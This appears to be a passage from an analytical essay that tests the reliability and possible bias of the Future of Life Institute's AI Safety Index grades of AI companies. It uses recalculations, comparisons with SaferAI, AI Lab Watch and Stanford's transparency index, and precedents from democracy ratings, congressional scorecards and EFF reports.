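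Even a perfect test of this kind would detect only bias connected with a company's identity. A reviewer who thinks no plan for controlling superintelligence is good enough would fail a plan whether or not it named the company.

### Panels with opposed views

A bias connected with worldview should show up if a grader's panel includes people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Niu and colleagues, in *Comparing RMPA Evaluation Methods*, mention more diverse pools of raters as one strategy that researchers have discussed for reducing bias. For grading AI companies, the most relevant diversity is in beliefs about AI.

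Before seeing any evidence, reviewers would answer a few questions, such as how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and whether they support a ban on superintelligence. The grader would then compare the grades given by the more and less worried reviewers and publish each group's average. If both groups gave a company the same grade for Governance & Accountability, readers could use that grade whatever their own views on AI, but if the groups gave it a D and a B for Existential Safety, readers would know that the overall average reflected neither group's opinion.

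McManus and colleagues similarly compared examiners with different backgrounds. More experienced examiners were harsher, as were examiners from ethnic minorities, while men and women did not differ overall. But comparing marks alone can't show whether the experienced examiners were too harsh or noticed faults that the others missed.

With seven reviewers, even a large gap between worried and sceptical reviewers could be due to chance. Suppose four worried reviewers give a company an average of 1.2 and three sceptics give it 1.8, and grades within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6. The gap is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.46. Combining grades across nine companies and six domains helps less than it seems to, because the same seven people produce all the grades. With 20 reviewers on each side, the standard error would fall to 0.19.

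A grader that uses a mixed panel also has to decide how many sceptics to include. An equal split would put the average grade halfway between the two groups, which is right only if the truth happens to be there. Publishing each group's grades separately avoids that problem and makes the choice of balance less important.

### A rubric for safety frameworks

Some of these ideas appear in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), published three months before FLI's first Index. In it, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, suggest how governments, researchers and campaigners could grade companies' written frameworks.

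Their rubric has seven criteria, made more concrete by 21 indicators.

| Question | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? | Credibility, robustness |
| Will the company follow it? | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of the staff responsible |
| Can outsiders check? | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Graders give each criterion a letter from A to F, including an E. One of the three ways to do this is a survey, in which independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade separately. The report can then include the variance of the grades as well as the average. If the grades had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the average would be 0.13 with 20 experts and 0.23 with seven.

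In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and can then change their grades. This can correct simple mistakes, such as a missed document. But Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the views of "leading" experts instead of the best arguments. Discussion can then raise agreement without making the grades more accurate, so the organization running the panel should also publish the grades from before the workshop.

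Auditors, the third option, would see confidential documents and interview staff. This would help most with questions that outsiders can rarely answer, such as whether the safety team has enough resources. But audits depend on the company's cooperation, and the rubric allows companies to commission the auditors themselves, which would again raise concerns about who funds the grading.

Alaga and colleagues regard agreement among experts as only weak evidence that a framework works, partly because the experts might be biased, and they rank it below empirical evidence. They also expect graders to differ, since qualities such as robustness are hard to measure and the middle grades are hard to tell apart.

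The rubric defines each letter grade partly by whether the company's effort is "commensurate with the stakes". Experts who disagree about how dangerous AI is can therefore be expected to give the same framework different grades.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the rubric among its references, which isn't the same as grading with it. Stelling and colleagues started from a different benchmark when they scored frameworks in 2025. They gave a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. Anyone who thinks a score is wrong can therefore change it and recalculate the result.

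### Changing the reviewers or the weights

That kind of recalculation is a sensitivity check, which shows how much a result depends on one person or one choice. The simplest version leaves out each reviewer in turn. Suppose seven reviewers give a company an average of 2.0, a C, including one F. Without the F, the average rises to 2.33, a C+. The grader should disclose that the company's grade depends on a single reviewer. Using the median, the middle grade when all seven are in order, would limit the effect of any one person.

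Dropping a domain or changing its weight works the same way. A hypothetical company scores 2.4 in five domains and 1.0 in Existential Safety.

| Weight of Existential Safety | Overall score | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 2.40 | C+ |
| Same as the others | 2.17 | C |
| Three times the others | 1.88 | C- |

No single set of weights is correct, so a grader could try thousands of sets and report how often each company comes first or fails. A company that scores at least as high as another in every domain can't fall behind it, whatever the weights.

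Alaga and colleagues avoid the problem by recommending against a single overall grade. They note that a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it got an A for everything else. For graders who do want a total, they suggest multiplying the scores for the three categories, so that one very low score greatly lowers the total. Their formula also multiplies each category by a weight, but the weights don't affect the ranking because they multiply every company's total by the same amount. A grader who wanted one category to count for more would have to raise its score to a higher power.

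A reader with a spreadsheet can drop a single indicator from the Stanford transparency index in minutes. This is harder with the AI Safety Index because FLI's reviewers grade whole domains. They would have to grade Information Sharing again to show the effect of leaving out the superintelligence statement.

Whoever runs these checks should list them in advance, so that critics and defenders of the grades can't pick the results that suit them. With seven reviewers, 37 indicators and six domains, some combination would probably raise a company's grade by a letter, though many would not.

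A result can pass every check and still be wrong. If all seven reviewers are half a grade too harsh, leaving out any one of them barely changes the average, so the grades look robust even though they are too low.

### Comparing grades with later events

The most direct way to find a shared bias is to compare grades with something the panel didn't produce, such as the engineers' repeat readings in Gujarat. Grades of AI companies could be compared with later events, such as a regulator finding that a company broke its own framework. They could also be compared with evidence that becomes public after the grading, such as leaked documents showing whether a company ran the tests it had promised.

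If the grades are informative, companies with high grades for Governance & Accountability should break fewer promises in the following year. The events used to check the grades must not have influenced them. If a company got a low grade because of a scandal, the same scandal can't be used as evidence that the grade was informative.

With only nine companies, the panel's ranking would have to correlate with the later ranking by events at about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The events are also hard to compare across companies. A company with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a million, and a company that reports its failures honestly may look worse than one that hides them.

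Catastrophes are too rare to be useful for detecting bias in a panel. Suppose each of nine companies had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, which most people would consider appalling. There would still be a 91% chance of a year without a catastrophe, compared with 99.9% if each company's chance were only 0.01%. Both a worried panel and a relaxed one should expect a quiet year, so a quiet year is little evidence of which panel is right.

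Even a strong correlation would support only the ranking, because lowering every grade by half a point changes neither the correlation nor the ICC. No event can show that a company deserved a C instead of a D, because the grades don't predict anything definite and there is no agreed true score to compare them with.

Graders could check part of their work for bias by making predictions. Along with their grades, reviewers could state how likely each company is, within a year, to release a model before finishing the tests it promised, weaken its safety framework or miss a deadline it set itself. Ten such questions for each of nine companies would produce 90 predictions a year. If the panel gave these events an average probability of 40% and only 20% of them happened, the panel was probably too pessimistic, and everyone could see that even if all seven reviewers had agreed.

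This would test reviewers' judgement about companies' behaviour over the next year or so. It would be a much weaker test of their judgement on Existential Safety, where experts disagree mostly about the longer term.

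## What do the checks show when applied to the published grades?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) doesn't release its reviewers' individual grades, so outsiders can't run most of the checks that exam boards and V-Dem use. They can't calculate how closely the seven reviewers agreed, how severe each one was, or whether the more worried reviewers gave lower grades. But FLI does publish a letter grade for every company in every domain, which is enough to test how far the July 2026 results depend on particular domains. The recalculations below are not FLI's own, and they use only its published letter grades and scores.

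### Leaving out Existential Safety

Existential Safety is the domain that depends most on how dangerous a reviewer thinks AI is, so it is the obvious one to remove. The overall score is the average of six domain scores. Without one domain, it becomes

(6 × overall score − removed domain's score) / 5

FLI doesn't publish Anthropic's numerical score for Existential Safety, but its D+ means a score of at least 1.3 and less than 1.7. Anthropic's overall score of 2.66 is the average of six domains, so its domain scores add up to 15.96. Without Existential Safety, its average would be between (15.96 − 1.7) / 5 = 2.85 and (15.96 − 1.3) / 5 = 2.93. A B- runs from 2.7 up to 3.0, so Anthropic would rise from a C+ to a B-.

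The table does the same for the four highest companies. It also shows what happens without Information Sharing, and without either domain.

| Company | Published | Without Existential Safety | Without Information Sharing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | 2.85–2.93 (B-) | 2.45–2.53 (C+) | 2.68–2.84 (C+ or B-) |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | 2.40–2.48 (C+) | 2.14–2.20 (C) | 2.25–2.42 (C or C+) |
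| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | 2.15–2.21 (C) | 1.81–1.87 (C-) | 2.00–2.09 (C) |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | 1.44–1.58 (D+) | 1.24–1.32 (D or D+) | 1.38–1.60 (D+) |

Removing Existential Safety makes little difference to the grades of the lower-ranked companies. Z.ai and Alibaba would get a D- or a D, xAI would get an F or a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral would still fail. The order of the companies would stay the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba, which are 0.01 apart, could swap.

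These figures assume that FLI rounds domain scores down to a letter, as it appears to do with overall scores. Rounding to the nearest letter would not change the three leaders' new grades. The July 2025 edition gave domain scores as numbers, so no assumption is needed. In that edition, Anthropic's other five domains averaged 2.97, which would also have raised its C+ to a B-.

A reader who thinks the domain is too speculative to grade can raise Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades by one step. This is a modest correction, especially for OpenAI, which missed a C+ by only 0.02 points.

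Removing a company's worst subject will always raise its average, though, and Existential Safety isn't the only domain where FLI's views matter. Information Sharing includes the indicators that give companies credit for endorsing the superintelligence statement or warning the public about catastrophe. It is also the leaders' best domain, and without it Google DeepMind would fall to a C-. With both domains removed, the four companies end up close to their published scores, because Information Sharing raises the leaders' averages and Existential Safety lowers them.

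This doesn't rule out bias from the disputed indicators in Information Sharing. Most of that domain covers ordinary disclosure, such as publishing a model's instructions, and those ordinary indicators may be raising the leaders' scores. An outsider can't separate their effect from that of the disputed indicators.

### Changing the weights

FLI weights the six domains equally, but a reader who cares more about whistleblowing than watermarking might weight them differently. The largest gap in the table separates Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind from Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Each of the first three has a higher letter grade in every domain than any of the other six, so no set of domain weights can put one of the six above one of the three.

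The order within the top three is also fairly secure. FLI reports that Anthropic leads in every domain except Risk Assessment, where OpenAI leads. Both have a C+ there, so OpenAI's advantage is less than 0.4 points. Risk Assessment would have to count for about 57% of the score before OpenAI could come first, assuming the other five domains shared the remaining weight equally.

Meta's fourth place is less secure. It got a D- in Current Harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-. If the weight on Current Harms rose from 17% and the other domains again shared the rest equally, both Chinese companies would overtake Meta at somewhere between 38% and 49%, depending on where each score lies within its letter grade. A reader who worries mainly about the harm AI does today could reasonably choose a weight that high.

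Neither check can detect a bias that all the reviewers share. If they had all overrated the three leaders for the same reason, the pattern would be the same.

Changing the domain weights also can't add an indicator that FLI left out. The Stanford transparency index, for example, covers the energy, carbon and water that companies use to train a model, but none of FLI's 37 indicators does. FLI acknowledges that its benchmarks miss environmental harms. If the three leaders did badly on such an indicator, their lead would shrink, but recalculating from the published letter grades couldn't show this.

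### SaferAI's ratings

Other graders offer a different kind of check because they chose their own criteria and used other people to apply them. SaferAI scores each of its 65 criteria from 0% to 100% and groups them under four equally weighted headings. Firm commitments earn higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider".

On Stelling and colleagues' team, one researcher gave the first scores under three of the headings and another did so for governance. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. They publish no agreement statistic, and one calculated from the final scores would mean little because the team had already settled most of its differences. Measuring agreement would require two people to score the same criteria separately before discussing them.

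| Company | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
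| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |

NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere scored between 8% and 16%. Scores are low partly by design, because the criteria, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational, come from industries that have managed serious risks for decades. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would score only 51%. A 34% from SaferAI and a C+ from FLI can't be used to check each other's severity, because neither scale has an outside reference point.

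SaferAI's ranking is more sensitive to its headings than FLI's is to its domains. Without the governance heading, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic for first place, averaging 33% to Anthropic's 29%. G42 would average about 20% and drop from third to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. G42's third place depends entirely on its governance scores, which cover matters such as who makes decisions and who audits them. An adviser can improve this part of a framework fairly easily because other industries have models to copy. Anyone who suspects favouritism can check each of G42's governance scores against SaferAI's published reasons, but nobody can check FLI's grades this way.

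Stelling and colleagues also credit a framework for having a process, even if the process is poor. A company could commit to an outside audit and then choose a weak auditor without losing points.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch measures something closer to what FLI measures, since it covers companies' actions as well as their documents. Stein-Perlman lists steps that companies could take to make AI safer and scores seven companies on each one. With only one rater, agreement between raters can't be calculated, but Stein-Perlman could score the same evidence again after several months and publish how many scores changed.

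The scores vary a lot by subject. In July 2025, Anthropic scored 35% for sharing information about risks, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%, while Meta, Microsoft and DeepSeek scored zero. For planning, which covers preparing for dangerous capabilities that arrive soon, Google DeepMind scored 26%, Anthropic 14%, Microsoft 1% and the other four zero.

Stein-Perlman writes on the AI Lab Watch site about being worried that powerful AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Disclosing this helps readers, but people at FLI have a similar outlook, so agreement between AI Lab Watch and FLI would be weak evidence that the outlook hadn't affected the scores.

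### The Stanford transparency index

The Stanford team publishes the best evidence of consistency. For the 2025 edition, two members separately gave each of 13 companies a point or no point on each of 100 indicators. The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 items, up from about 85% in the two earlier editions, according to Wan and colleagues.

Some of that agreement is due to chance. Before companies responded, the average score was about 31 out of 100. Two scorers who gave points at random at that rate would agree 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). Cohen's kappa is therefore about (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) = 0.75, which is good but less impressive than 89%. Agreement is also easier on this task because whether a company names its cloud provider has a more definite answer than whether its plan for controlling superintelligence is credible.

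The team's search for evidence was less reliable than its scoring. Six companies did not prepare their own reports, so the team searched for their disclosures both by hand and with an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the team's experienced researchers had missed for 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information that the agent had missed for eight. FLI's staff do a similar search for the Index, so some of its "Not Mentioned" entries may be disclosures the staff missed.

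Among the companies that FLI also grades, the scores were as follows.

| Company | Stanford score, December 2025 | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Stanford team |
| Google | 41 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Stanford team |
| Meta | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Stanford team |
| Mistral | 18 | Stanford team |
| xAI | 14 | Stanford team |

Like FLI's work, the Stanford paper contains proofreading errors. One passage gives Anthropic a score of 43 and Meta 28, but the average for all companies, 40.69, is correct only if their scores are 46 and 31. The companies rank in the same order either way.

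In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the Stanford team's first edition, from the same year, actually measured how well companies document a commercial product. The critics, who wrote for the open-model group EleutherAI, pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 48% although OpenAI had revealed almost nothing about how it made the model. Releasing a model's weights and training data, which researchers care about most, earned only three of the 100 points.

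The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open research model. It lost several points for facts that its documentation did contain, such as who owned the computers. More than ten other questions, including how many people the model affects, made no sense for a model that anyone can download. When the critics corrected the scoring, BLOOM-Z got 85%, while the highest official score for any model that year was 54%. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOM-Z or belonged to institutions that had, which gave them a stake in the result. Readers can check their factual corrections against the documents.

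The Stanford team has since dealt with some of these complaints. It now gives a company credit for saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. A company can no longer claim that outsiders can reproduce its tests unless it releases the code and prompts. Nathan Lambert, the first-named critic, helped review the new indicators.

The critics also predicted that companies would game the index by paying people to write documents. There is some evidence for this. Companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as the others in 2025, and IBM, the top scorer, wrote almost every answer in the format of the team's examples. But IBM also met six indicators that no other company did, and it was the only one to name the sources of its licensed data. The index does some good if companies have to disclose such information to score well.

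Comparing editions is as risky here as with FLI's Index. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that AI companies became less transparent because the average score fell from 58 to 40. Yet 55 of the 100 indicators were new, Stanford CRFM describes making several of the others harder, and the set of companies changed. Some of the decline is real, since OpenAI stopped naming its cloud provider and AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, but it is hard to tell how much from the averages.

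### How closely the graders agree

A rank correlation compares two rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With n companies and no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) and SaferAI both graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta in 2025. FLI's December edition ranked them in that order. SaferAI had the same top two but put Meta third, Google DeepMind fourth and xAI fifth. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 6, so the Spearman rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

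| Graders, all December 2025 | Shared companies | Rank correlation | Chance of one this high if the rankings were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLI and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 | 12% |
| FLI and Stanford | 7 | 0.71 | 4% |
| SaferAI and Stanford | 6 | 0.54 | 15% |

With so few companies, a single company can change the correlation a great deal. When FLI moved xAI below Meta in July 2026, the correlation between its grades and SaferAI's 2025 ratings rose from 0.70 to 0.90.

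The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) July 2025 Index is the edition closest in time to AI Lab Watch, and the two grade six of the same companies. AI Lab Watch's scores on sharing risk information correlate with FLI's overall ranking at 0.93, and its scores on planning correlate at 0.54. The planning figure is unreliable because four of the six companies tied at zero.

Some of this agreement comes from shared sources. FLI borrows indicators and evidence from SaferAI and research listings from AI Lab Watch, and SaferAI cites AI Lab Watch for evidence about xAI's Grok 4. Semafor reported that SaferAI released its 2025 ratings on Thursday, 17 July, the same date as FLI's Summer edition.

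A shared belief that companies should plan for catastrophe would also make the graders' scores more similar. Agreement among the three separate scorecards is therefore weaker confirmation of the results than a reader might think.

The Stanford index is a better comparison. FLI doesn't take its indicators from the index, though it uses two safety benchmarks from the same Stanford centre. The people behind the index also have more varied views, and its advisory board includes Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*. The index's main drawback is that it measures what companies disclose rather than what they do.

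FLI and Stanford gave the same three companies the top spots among the seven they both graded. Two unrelated rankings would have the same top three about 3% of the time, since there are 35 ways to choose three companies from seven. FLI and Stanford agree much less about the other four. FLI ranked xAI highest of these, followed by Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, while Stanford ranked DeepSeek highest and xAI lowest. The correlation between the two rankings of these four companies is −0.4.

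Ten of the Stanford team's indicators cover risks and measures to reduce them, which makes them closer to FLI's subject than the rest. On those ten alone, the correlation with FLI's December 2025 ranking rises to 0.80. Anthropic and OpenAI tie for first with seven points each, Google has three, and xAI and Alibaba have none.

This is the strongest outside support for FLI's division between the three leaders and the rest, but it has another possible explanation. Both graders depend on what companies publish or tell them. A company with a large policy staff will publish more and answer more questions, so both graders will rate it more highly, whether or not it behaves more responsibly.

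That comparison excludes Mistral, which was not in FLI's December 2025 edition. When FLI ranked it last in July 2026, Mistral blamed the result on a framework designed for closed models. The Stanford index is harder to dismiss on those grounds, because open developers score higher there on average and the team assessed Mistral on Medium 3, whose weights the company had not released. Mistral scored 18 points on the index, earning none of the 34 available for how it built the model. Mistral may still be right about some of FLI's indicators, but they aren't the only evidence for its low rank.

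### What sustainability ratings suggest

Investors have faced the same problem for years with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies that sell such ratings. The correlation between two agencies' ratings of the same companies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54.

The graders of AI companies agree with each other about as well as sustainability rating agencies do, or slightly better. The comparison is loose, because the sustainability figures cover hundreds of companies and the AI grades cover five to seven. Agreement at that level also isn't a high standard, since an investor who switched from one sustainability agency to another could end up with a very different list of good companies.

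The paper also distinguishes three reasons agencies disagree. They may cover different subjects (scope), use different evidence for the same subject (measurement), or weight the subjects differently.

| Source of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% |
| Scope | 38% |
| Weights | 6% |

SaferAI and FLI disagree over Meta and Google DeepMind, seemingly mostly because they grade different sets of subjects. They nearly agreed in 2025 on frameworks, the one subject both cover.

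Outsiders can freely vary only the domain weights in FLI's Index, and no set of weights displaces the three leaders. But weights mattered least in the sustainability ratings, so this finding may rule out only a minor source of error. Nobody outside FLI can test the larger sources, because that would require different indicators or a different panel.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect in the agencies' scores for individual categories.

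A company that does well in one domain of FLI's grades nearly always does well in the others, as a halo effect would produce. If each letter counts as the lowest score it can stand for, the average correlation between two domains across the nine companies is 0.85. Current Harms, which relies partly on benchmark results that reviewers can't adjust, fits the pattern least, with an average correlation of 0.72 with the other domains, compared with an average of 0.92 among the other five.

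The four headings in SaferAI's ratings have an average correlation of only 0.60. SaferAI's scorers assessed one criterion at a time, which leaves less room for a general impression to affect the scores. But all twelve of its companies had published a framework, while four of FLI's nine had not. That wider range of companies would raise FLI's correlations even without a halo effect. A company that takes safety seriously should also do well in several domains, which would raise the correlations too.

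FLI could tell these explanations apart using grades it already has, by comparing pairs of a company's domain grades from the same reviewer with pairs from two different reviewers. If the company is good at everything, the grades within both kinds of pair should be about equally similar. If grades from the same reviewer are clearly more alike, that reviewer's general impression of the company is probably affecting them.

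## What happened to other ratings run by advocacy groups?

FLI published its first Index in December 2024, so its grades don't yet have a long track record. Other advocacy groups have rated countries, politicians and companies for much longer. Outsiders have measured the bias in some of these ratings, often by comparing different groups' ratings of the same things.

### Freedom House and the Cold War

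Freedom House, an American non-profit that supports democracy movements abroad, has rated countries' political rights and civil liberties every year since 1972. In recent decades most of its income has come from the US government, so critics suspect it of favouring US allies.

Almendron's *Should we trust democracy ratings?* reports that the US government uses democracy ratings to decide which countries qualify for aid from the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an agency that has paid out more than $10 billion since 2004. Officials in rated countries celebrate good scores and often dispute bad ones, though some use bad scores to argue for reform.

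V-Dem uses several experts per country, but for most of its first two decades Freedom House relied mainly on one man, Raymond Gastil. Bollen and Paxton (2000), in *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, worked out how far Gastil's own leanings had affected the ratings from 1972 to 1988. They treated each rating as a sum of three parts:

rating = a × democracy + b × the rater's tilt + random error

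A single rating per country can't separate these parts, but Gastil gave each country two, one for political rights and one for civil liberties. Leonard Sussman, a Freedom House colleague, rated print and broadcast freedom, and Arthur Banks, who compiled a separate data archive, rated four features of political systems. If Gastil's two ratings resemble each other more than the countries' level of democracy can explain, the extra resemblance probably comes from Gastil.

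Tilt accounted for nearly 40% of the variance in one of Banks's ratings and roughly 10% in several others. Gastil's political rights scale was the best of the eight: 94% of its variance reflected the model's measure of democracy.

Bollen and Paxton then looked for traits of countries that predicted each rater's tilt. Traits that made a country politically or culturally closer to the rater predicted it consistently, while news coverage, wars and riots did not. The table shows how communist (Marxist-Leninist) governments fared compared with others, in standard deviations of each rater's tilt.

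| | 1972 | 1975 | 1980 | 1984 | 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastil (Freedom House) | −1.16 | −0.87 | −0.88 | −0.43 | −0.38 |
| Banks | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

Gastil's figure for 1988 and Banks's for 1972 and 1975 are not statistically significant. Gastil also tended to favour Catholic and Protestant countries and, in the 1980s, monarchies. By the model's estimates for around 1980, a one-standard-deviation change in Gastil's bias moved a rating by a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The penalty for a communist government in 1980 was therefore about one point, which is large enough to affect a close comparison but too small to move a country between dictatorship and democracy.

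The figures show that Gastil and Banks leaned in opposite directions, but not which of them was closer to the truth. Bollen and Paxton admit they have no "gold standard" of democracy to compare the ratings with. If all three raters had shared a bias, the model would have counted it as democracy. Gastil's and Sussman's biases had a correlation of about 0.8, as one would expect of colleagues who could discuss their ratings.

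Applying this method to AI companies would require several graders who each score at least two subjects, and far more companies than the nine FLI grades. Bollen and Paxton used between 129 and 146 countries for the figures in the table.

In *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (2016), Steiner directly tested whether Freedom House favoured American allies. Steiner calculated how far Freedom House's score for each country differed from those in other democracy indices. If Freedom House had no political bias, a country's ties to the United States, such as similar alliances, should not have predicted the difference.

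Freedom House's ratings showed a strong and consistent bias toward US allies up to 1988. From 1989 the results are less consistent and only hint at a bias. The Cold War was ending and Gastil's successors were taking over the ratings at about the same time, so either change could explain the improvement. Most of the later data stop in 2000, and Steiner warns against applying the findings to recent ratings.

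The test could show the same pattern without any bias if Freedom House were more accurate than the other indices and the United States were friendlier with genuine democracies. Steiner finds this implausible because several benchmarks and several measures of American ties gave similar results. The test also can't detect a Western outlook that all the indices share.

A more recent critique, Hudson Institute's *Freedom House Turns Partisan*, accuses the organisation of bias against mainstream conservative parties, based on its reports on five democracies. This evidence is weaker than Steiner's because it comes from a reading of selected reports, not a statistical test.

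In 2023, two political scientists, Little and Meng, found that democracy had held steady over the previous decade on measures that are easy to observe, such as election outcomes and killings of journalists. Freedom House had reported 17 years of decline. Its reply, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, attributes the difference to civil liberties that simple counts miss. That could be right, but bad news in the media could also have made all the experts who rate countries too gloomy.

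### Scorecards of American legislators

American interest groups rate members of Congress by how often they vote the way the group wants. Americans for Democratic Action (ADA), a liberal group, and the American Conservative Union (ACU) each choose a set of votes every year and score members from 0 to 100. Their supporters fund the work. The votes are public, so anyone can check every entry.

A group can still influence the scores by choosing which votes to count. James Snyder argued in *Artificial Extremism in Interest Group Ratings* (1992) that groups tend to leave out lopsided votes, and that this makes legislators look more extreme than they are.

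To see how, imagine 100 legislators spread evenly along a line from 0, furthest from the group's views, to 100, closest to them. They hold nine votes. In each vote, everybody above a dividing point votes the group's way. The dividing points are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. A legislator at 35 votes with the group three times, when the dividing point is 10, 20 or 30.

| Legislator's position | Score on all nine votes | Score on three close votes (40, 50, 60) | Score on three votes that split the group's allies (60, 70, 80) |
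|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| 35 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 45 | 44% | 33% | 0% |
| 55 | 56% | 67% | 0% |
| 65 | 67% | 100% | 33% |
| 85 | 89% | 100% | 100% |

If the group counts all nine votes, the scores of the legislators at 35 and 65 differ by 33 points. If it counts only the close votes, their scores differ by 100 points, even though nobody has changed a vote or recorded one wrongly. The moderate at 65 then gets the same perfect score as the enthusiast at 85.

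The last column shows another distortion, which arises when a group picks votes that distinguish among its allies and pays less attention to differences among its opponents. In the example, this gives everyone from 15 to 55 a zero. In *The R2 = .93*, Brunell, Koetzle and colleagues (1999) suspected that the ADA and ACU both did this, and looked for the distortion in the two groups' scores from 1971 to 1996.

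The ADA's scores fit that description well. House Republicans averaged 17 with a standard deviation of 19, while Democrats averaged 64 with a standard deviation of 28. The ACU's scores fit it less well, because Democrats' scores bunched near zero but had a slightly larger standard deviation than Republicans'.

Americans for Democratic Action (ADA) gives high scores to liberals, and the American Conservative Union (ACU) gives them to conservatives. The two groups largely agreed on who was liberal and who was conservative, with a correlation of −0.93 between their Senate scores, even though they chose different votes to score. In 1995, the ACU used only one of the ADA's 20 Senate votes. They agreed much less about individuals at the extremes. When the ACU gave a House member a 0, the ADA gave that member 100 only 18.5% of the time.

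A high correlation between two graders, such as FLI and Stanford, can therefore hide large disagreements about particular companies.

How much the distortion matters depends on how the ratings are used. Keith Krehbiel's reply to Snyder, *Deference, Extremism, and Interest Group Ratings* (1994), found that artificial extremism tended to bias tests of whether congressional committees have unusual members, but that the bias was small and unlikely to lead to a wrong conclusion. When Brunell and colleagues used the ACU's scores to correct the ADA's in a study of party loyalty, the estimated effect of ideology rose by about 11%.

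Changing the list of votes every year can also change a legislator's score when their position hasn't changed. In the example, the legislator at 45 could score 44%, 33% or 0%. Groseclose, Levitt and Snyder, in *Comparing Interest Group Scores across Time and Chambers*, designed an adjustment for this that works like correcting prices for inflation. Herron (2000), in *Cutpoint-Adjusted Interest Group Ratings*, developed a different adjustment for distortions caused by the way groups calculate their scores.

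FLI could create artificial extremism by favouring indicators that reveal differences between companies. Dropping an indicator on which every company does well, like dropping a lopsided vote, widens the gap between the best and worst companies. It also makes the whole industry look worse. FLI's reviewers can allow for this because they grade by judgement, whereas a scorecard uses simple arithmetic.

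Readers can also misunderstand a score if they don't know what the rater wants. Broockman, Kaufman and Lenz (2023), in *Heuristic Projection*, found that voters often assumed an interest group shared their views when it didn't. Some then thought better of a representative the group had praised, when the praise should have lowered their opinion. These studies of scorecards don't establish whether the scores changed how legislators voted.

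### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's stars

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is an American non-profit that campaigns for privacy and free speech online. From 2011 to 2017 it published a yearly report, "Who Has Your Back", on how technology companies respond when the government asks for their users' data.

*Who Has Your Back?* (Cardozo, Cohn and colleagues, 2014) gave each company a star for every criterion it met out of six, such as requiring a warrant before handing over messages and publishing figures on government requests. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) worked from public documents, told each company what it had found, and let the company offer evidence of better policies before publication.

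Yes-or-no criteria still required judgement. For the 2017 edition, EFF had to decide whether Apple's policies kept data from reaching the government outside legal channels. Apple's law enforcement guidelines stated this clearly, but its privacy policy was weaker. EFF gave Apple the star, quoted both passages and explained its decision, so readers who disagreed could discount the star.

Companies' policies changed a lot between 2011 and 2017. In 2011, Comcast, Myspace, Skype and Verizon got no stars. Apple went from one star in 2013 to all six in 2014. By 2017, all 26 companies required a warrant for users' content and published data on government requests.

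EFF's explanations for this differ. In 2014 Cardozo and colleagues wrote that the changes were probably a reaction to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance the year before. In *Who Has Your Back?* (2015), EFF said it was proud of the report's role in pushing companies to change. The disclosures and the report could both have contributed, since the disclosures gave companies a reason to reassure their customers and EFF's criteria listed ways to do so. How much the report contributed is unknown, because nobody compared the rated companies with similar ones that EFF had left out.

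EFF responded to the improvement by making the test harder. In 2011 a company only had to say that it told users about government requests. By 2017 it had to promise to tell them before handing over the data, with narrow exceptions. Some companies lost stars without weakening their policies, so fewer stars didn't necessarily mean worse conduct.

According to EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2017), every criterion was something at least one company already did, so a perfect score was always possible, unlike an A in FLI's Existential Safety domain.

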